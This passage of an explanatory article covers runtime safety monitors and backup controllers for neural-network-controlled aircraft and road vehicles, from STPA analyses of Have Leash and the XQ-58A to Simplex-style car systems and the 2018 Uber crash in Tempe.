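They used *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method for finding unsafe interactions between people, software and machines. Analysts first draw a diagram of everything that gives commands or receives information. For each command or signal, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long. They then work out what could cause each unsafe case and write a requirement to prevent it.

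Have Leash would have three layers of protection:

1. A filter adjusts the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area.
2. A second monitor switches control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as speed, roll or acceleration.
3. The safety pilot can take control at any time.

These layers could interfere with each other. Suppose the filter orders a turn at 3.5 times the force of gravity to avoid a collision, but the second monitor allows only 3. The aircraft would exceed the limit mid-manoeuvre, and the monitor would suddenly hand control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues therefore ask how much buffer the filter needs to avoid triggering the second monitor too often.

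The table gives other problems they foresaw with activating the system, intervening or handing over control.

| Foreseen problem | Proposed requirement or response |
|---|---|
| The network takes over too close to the lead aircraft or the boundary | Check both distances before the test begins |
| Someone changes the boundary during the flight | Make the change while the safety pilot is flying |
| The filter fails or cannot find a safe command | Send an error signal and switch automatically to the safety pilot |
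| The filter's manoeuvre harms the aircraft or the pilot | Keep it within the aircraft's limits and what the pilot's body can withstand |
| The filter intervenes needlessly or misses a danger | Set acceptable rates for both errors during design |
| The lead aircraft's position report is late, missing or wrong | Tolerate small delays, check that values are reasonable and follow a contingency plan for larger errors |

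The first check matters because a wingman may be exactly at the minimum distance from the lead but already closing too fast to avoid a collision.

The safety pilot is also a backup with limits. Hobbs and colleagues list distraction, heavy workload, disorientation and loss of consciousness among the conditions that could lead to a hazard. A pilot watching for one kind of danger could also assume that the filter handles another.

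They address this risk for what they call soft safety constraints, which the filter does not enforce. For example, the wingman should approach at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the lead. From 100 feet away, the pilot would have 10 seconds before the aircraft met at that speed, but only two seconds at 50 feet per second. The analysis requires the team to tell the safety pilot that the filter does not protect against these violations, and the pilot decides whether to intervene.

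### The XQ-58A's safety systems

The US Air Force also used STPA before flying neural networks on the XQ-58A, a large military drone. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the July 2023 test as the first time machine learning agents flew a drone in its size class. The networks, trained in simulation, commanded the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration.

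The aircraft's flight computer limited the size of each command. It also disabled the network if the aircraft went outside preset speed or altitude limits. Another automatic system then brought the wings and nose level, held the current speed and gave control to a remote pilot. The pilot could also disable the network, and the network was supposed to disable itself if it exceeded the limits.

The analysts assumed that the network could do anything at any time and asked whether these protections would be enough. They found three weaknesses in the design but do not report that any caused an incident in flight.

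The command limiter checked each command separately and had no memory of earlier ones. It could allow a hard pull-up together with a very low throttle setting, a combination that could make the aircraft lose speed dangerously. It could also allow a network to command alternating left and right rolls in growing swings, because each command would be within its limit even as the aircraft became harder to control. Bowers and Thomas recommend adding a mechanism that can prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

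The second weakness was that engineers could not easily change the automatic switch's speed and altitude limits. This made the switch hard to test, because the only way to trigger it in flight was to fly to the real limits. With adjustable limits, testers could, for example, temporarily raise a 5,000-foot altitude floor to 10,000 feet and descend through it with plenty of room to recover. NASA's virtual buildings served the same purpose.

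The third weakness was that the remote pilot's display did not clearly show whether the network was in control. It showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode. A pilot might therefore wait for the network to correct a problem when it was not flying the aircraft, or fail to realise that it was flying. Bowers and Thomas recommend a clear indication of the network's status.

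Bowers and Thomas judged the overall protection "effective but imperfect." The aircraft's own safety mechanisms would not prevent all the likely problems. The design was already fixed, so the team had to deal with some of them by changing the test procedures. Bowers and Thomas call this solution heavy-handed and recommend using STPA while engineers can still change the design. They also recommend allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

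## What tests and crashes of road vehicles have found

Cars with driver assistance can have several automatic functions that each operate the brakes and throttle. Cruise control may signal the car to speed up just as another function brakes for a pedestrian, so the car needs rules for choosing between them. These rules serve much the same purpose as the switching monitor in a Simplex system, even if none of the functions is a neural network.

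### Searching for faults in the rules

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues searched for faults in two versions of a partial self-driving system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg (*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, 2018). Each version had four functions. Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, sign recognition obeys stop signs and speed limits, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking prevents collisions with other objects.

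At every time step, each function outputs commands, and the rules determine which reach the brakes, throttle and steering. IEE's engineers had written a different set of rules for each version to resolve the conflicts they already knew about.

The search varied the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. A crash in the simulator would not prove that the rules were at fault, because pedestrian protection might have braked too late on its own. The researchers therefore gave each run a score for every combination of a branch in the rules and a safety requirement. The score falls from 3 to 0 as the run gets closer to exposing a fault:

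- Above 2, the run has not reached that branch of the rules.
- Between 1 and 2, it has reached the branch, but the rules have not overridden a safer command from the function responsible for the requirement.
- Between 0 and 1, the rules have overridden a safer command, but the car has not yet broken the requirement.
- At 0, all three things have happened.

A safer command means stronger braking or weaker acceleration. For example, the rules override a safer command if pedestrian protection commands 80% braking and the car brakes at 40%. As printed, the formula also treats two equal commands as an override, so a score of 0 does not prove that the rules caused the failure. The researchers established the cause separately, by counting a failure only if the car met the requirement when they repeated the run with the responsible function alone.

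They compared this score with two simpler ones. Each search ran for 12 hours, and they repeated it 20 times. The table gives the average number of failures found.

| What the search aimed for | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Reach every branch of the rules | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reach every branch and break a requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Reach every branch, override a safer command and break a requirement | 5.9 | 7.2 |

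All three searches reached every branch of the rules in every run, so a tester who measured only code coverage would have rated them equally. Code coverage has the same limitation for a Simplex switch, because one forward switch and one return switch can exercise all of its code without testing a handover at a dangerous moment.

The search stops looking at a combination once it has found one failure there, so these numbers do not measure how often the failures would occur on the road. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that the interactions had caused all four and said they had not known about them.

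### One failure step by step

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, describe a failure in a system with the same four functions. The car checks its rules in order and follows the first one whose condition is true. Two of the rules, in simplified form, are:

1. If the car is slower than the car ahead, use cruise control.
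2. If the car is above the speed limit and close to the sign, use sign recognition.

Suppose the car is driving at 60 kilometres per hour behind a car driving at 70, and they approach a sign that lowers the limit to 50. Sign recognition issues a command to brake, while cruise control issues a command to speed up and follow the car ahead. The first condition is true, because 60 is less than 70, so the car carries out the cruise control command. It never checks the second rule and passes the sign at 60 or more. Both functions worked as designed, and the only fault is the order of the rules.

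The researchers' repair program, ARIEL, swapped the two rules and made sign recognition take over farther from the sign. Swapping the rules alone might not have been enough. If sign recognition brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 21 metres to slow from 60 to 50 kilometres per hour. If it took over only 15 metres before the sign, the car would still pass the sign at 53 kilometres per hour.

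The repaired list appears to have another problem. The rule for stop signs still comes after the rule for cruise control, so a car that is slower than the one ahead could follow it past a stop sign. Other rules among the full system's 204 may prevent this, but engineers would have to repeat the search to find out.

ARIEL makes small changes to the rules' order, thresholds and comparisons, then reruns the tests to see whether the failures are less severe. One system had four failing tests and the other had two. ARIEL fixed all of them in each of 20 attempts, taking 5 hours on average for the first system and 11 for the second.

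The lead engineers usually suggested adding a rule for each failure the researchers showed them. They later agreed that changing the existing rules was better where possible, since a long list of rules is hard to maintain and a new rule can introduce new faults.

A repair counted as successful if the system passed the tests ARIEL had used to make the repair, nine for one system and seven for the other. The researchers do not report testing the repaired rules in other situations. The tests covered every branch of the rules, but the 2018 searches had shown that such tests can miss many failures.

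### Why four functions are harder than two controllers

A two-controller Simplex system has one forward switch and one return switch. When four functions can control the brakes, each can hand over to any of the other three, which gives 12 possible handovers.

The more important difference is that none of the four functions is a backup for the whole car, because each is responsible only for its own requirements. Pedestrian protection, for example, may stop the car in time to avoid a person crossing the road but not account for the vehicle behind. No function is always right, so the rules cannot simply default to one of them.

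SOTER's theorem about combined monitors does not apply either, because these functions share the brakes and throttle.

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that most simulations test one automated car among scripted traffic. Their search tool, EVITA, instead puts several automated cars in the same scenario and looks for many different interactions between them, while keeping the scenario as simple as possible. They report that it finds dangerous situations that current methods miss.

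### Blending two controllers on a model car

A sudden handover can jolt a vehicle. To avoid this, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, blended the commands of two controllers on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. The learned controller, a neural network, steers from camera images. The other uses conventional image processing to find the lane edges, then steers straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side.

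The conventional controller, intended as the safe backup, was safe in curves at up to 0.35 metres per second. At that speed, it left the track once in ten laps. At 0.65 metres per second, it left the track in curves ten times, compared with eight for the network. A monitor that switched to this backup in a fast curve would have been more likely to cause a failure than to prevent one.

The blended steering command is

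*θ* = *W*_L *θ*_L + *W*_C *θ*_C,

where *θ*_L and *θ*_C are the commands of the learned and conventional controllers, and the weights *W*_L and *W*_C add up to 1. An ordinary Simplex switch is the special case in which one weight is always 1 and the other 0. Ramakrishna and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the weights and the speed, with rewards for driving fast and staying near the centre of the track. The network's weight settled at about 0.95 on straight sections and 0.8 in curves.

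With the learned weights, the car left the track three times in ten laps at 0.65 metres per second, fewer than with either controller alone or with fixed weights. But the car was tested on a track where it had learned its weights, so the method may work less well elsewhere. The same lane-detection program supplied both the conventional steering and the estimate of whether the car was near the centre. If the program misread the lane, the car could receive a bad command and be rewarded for following it.

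Blending also gives up the Simplex safety argument, because the backup never has full control. Suppose the car is in a curve, the network steers 20 degrees the wrong way and the backup steers 30 degrees the right way. With a weight of 0.8 on the network and 0.2 on the backup, the car steers 10 degrees the wrong way. Ramakrishna and colleagues say their method suits only systems that can tolerate some violations, such as a model car leaving its track.

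Running both controllers also heated the car's Raspberry Pi 3 above 70 °C, the temperature at which it slows down to prevent damage. The researchers used a program to predict this overheating and move some of the work to a laptop or desktop over Wi-Fi, which lengthened the control cycle.

To compensate, the program lowered the top speed so that the car would travel no more than 9 centimetres per cycle, the distance it needed to begin a safe turn. This limits the car to 0.69 metres per second with the average cycle of 130 milliseconds, and to 0.45 metres per second with a cycle of 200 milliseconds. A full-size car could also slow down whenever its monitor or backup is running late.

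### Safe commands that make the journey fail

A monitor can also keep a car from crashing and still let it fail at its task. If a delivery vehicle has to take the next exit but its planner keeps it in the far lane, every command may be safe, but the vehicle will miss the exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests a monitor for such cases. The monitor simulates several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or no longer be able to complete its journey.

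In the tests, a faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, sent the car into restricted areas or used too much of the journey's budget. Each system had 108 runs. With no monitor, the car completed its journey in 44% of them. With an ordinary Simplex system, it also completed 44%, and the system detected none of the planning faults because it checked only for dangers such as collisions. The new monitor raised the success rate to 73%.

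A smaller test, with 36 runs per system, had a similar result. A neural network trained for motorway driving supplied the commands. The car completed 28% of its runs with the network alone, 25% with an ordinary Simplex system and 75% with the new monitor.

Simulating more steps ahead helped up to a point. When the monitor simulated only one step, the car completed 52% of its journeys, and the backup took over about 17 times per run. With four steps, the car completed 72%, with about five takeovers. But the four-step monitor also made more needless switches. In runs without faults, it rejected 8% of commands that would have been fine, compared with 1% for the one-step monitor.

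The backup, which follows the lane and slows down, had taken over in all 30 unsuccessful runs. Following the lane does not help a car that must change lanes to reach a checkpoint, and slowing down can make it run out of time.

The paper attributes most of the failures to this weak backup, although in nine runs the monitor also detected the problem late or not at all. In 24 of the 30 failures, the car broke a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle, as well as missing its destination.

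### Obstacles the monitor cannot see

A monitor can react only to obstacles that appear in its input data. If a neural network misses a parked car and the monitor relies on the same network for its information, the monitor will treat the road as clear and leave the network in control.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs that give the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. In the older one, Perception Simplex, a conventional program detects obstacles by grouping the points measured by a lidar, a sensor that scans the surroundings with a laser. If the program finds a dangerously positioned obstacle that the network has missed, the car brakes to a stop.

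Engineers can work out which obstacles this program is guaranteed to find. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is certain to be detected if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. A taller obstacle is therefore detectable from further away, and this distance limits how fast the car can safely drive.

Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to find an obstacle 1 metre tall from 40 metres away, but it is certain to find one 0.6 metres tall only from 20 metres away. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it can safely travel at up to about 19 metres per second on a road where every obstacle is at least 1 metre tall. If some are only 0.6 metres tall, the limit falls to about 12.8 metres per second.

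Perception Simplex often stops needlessly because it does not know where the lanes are. It may brake for a car parked in the next lane. The newer design, Synergistic Simplex, reduces these stops in two ways:

- The monitor uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.
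- Before braking, the monitor tells the learned system about the obstacle and asks for a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it instead of stopping.

Safety standards normally prohibit a verified monitor from relying on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the first change preserves the original guarantee under certain conditions. The most important condition is that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning neither uses the other's output. The guarantee covers a failure of obstacle detection alone, so neither design guarantees safety if lane detection fails too.

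### What the perception tests found

The researchers tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator, with clear weather and no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each system ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one in a neighbouring lane.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: journeys completed |
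|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

None of the systems hit the obstacle in the next lane, but Perception Simplex stopped needlessly in nine of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex in only three. Bansal and colleagues say Synergistic Simplex braked when the lane estimate placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. Three runs in ten is too many to call these cases rare, as they do. The journeys Synergistic Simplex completed took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

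The researchers tested the request for a new plan separately, in the nuPlan simulator, because the network used in CARLA could not accept such requests. The car completed its journey in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the monitor would brake. No experiment combined the two changes.

Even if the runs were independent, ten runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate was below about 26%, with 95% confidence. The researchers made the network miss the obstacle in every run, so the tests show how the monitor responds to such a fault but not how often the fault would occur.

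The tests also assumed that lane detection worked, so they did not cover the most worrying case, in which the network misses a parked car in the vehicle's own lane and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake because it ignores lanes, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle and might hit the parked car.

Bansal and colleagues reply that wrong lane estimates are dangerous anyway, since the car could drift into oncoming traffic. They compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which every Simplex car has to assume. They also describe the extra risk when both functions fail as marginal, but their own formula allows it to be large. It uses three probabilities:

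- *f*₁ is the chance that a lane error causes a failure by itself.
- *f*₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle causes a failure when no monitor intervenes.
- *f*₃ is the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor.

If both functions fail, the probability of a failure is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex. If *f*₁ is 0.2, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, these probabilities are 20% and 56%, and the network alone would fail 92% of the time.

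How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. In the CARLA tests, one neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections. Neither was computed from the other, but an unusual image could still make both wrong at once.

Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds when the obstacle is a vehicle moving away, which makes the designs suitable for motorways with separated carriageways. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

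### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The crash involved a handover comparable to the switch in a Simplex system, although the car was not such a system and its only backup during the test was a human operator. Two design decisions left very little chance that the handover would happen in time.

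The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The software then waited for one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because the software often raised false alarms, and the company did not want them to make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was supposed to let the software check the danger and give the operator time to take over. The operator was looking down for much of the approach and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

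After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alarm and began gradual braking 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (about 17 metres per second).

Uber's car was probably already outside the recoverable region when the software recognised the danger. It was travelling at about 19 metres per second, roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian. At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop. Immediate full braking would still have reduced the impact speed to about 8 metres per second.

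The second decision was to disable the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber was concerned that Volvo's radar and its own might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its emergency braking active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that a working independent backup could have made a large difference.

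After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on while the automated system was driving.
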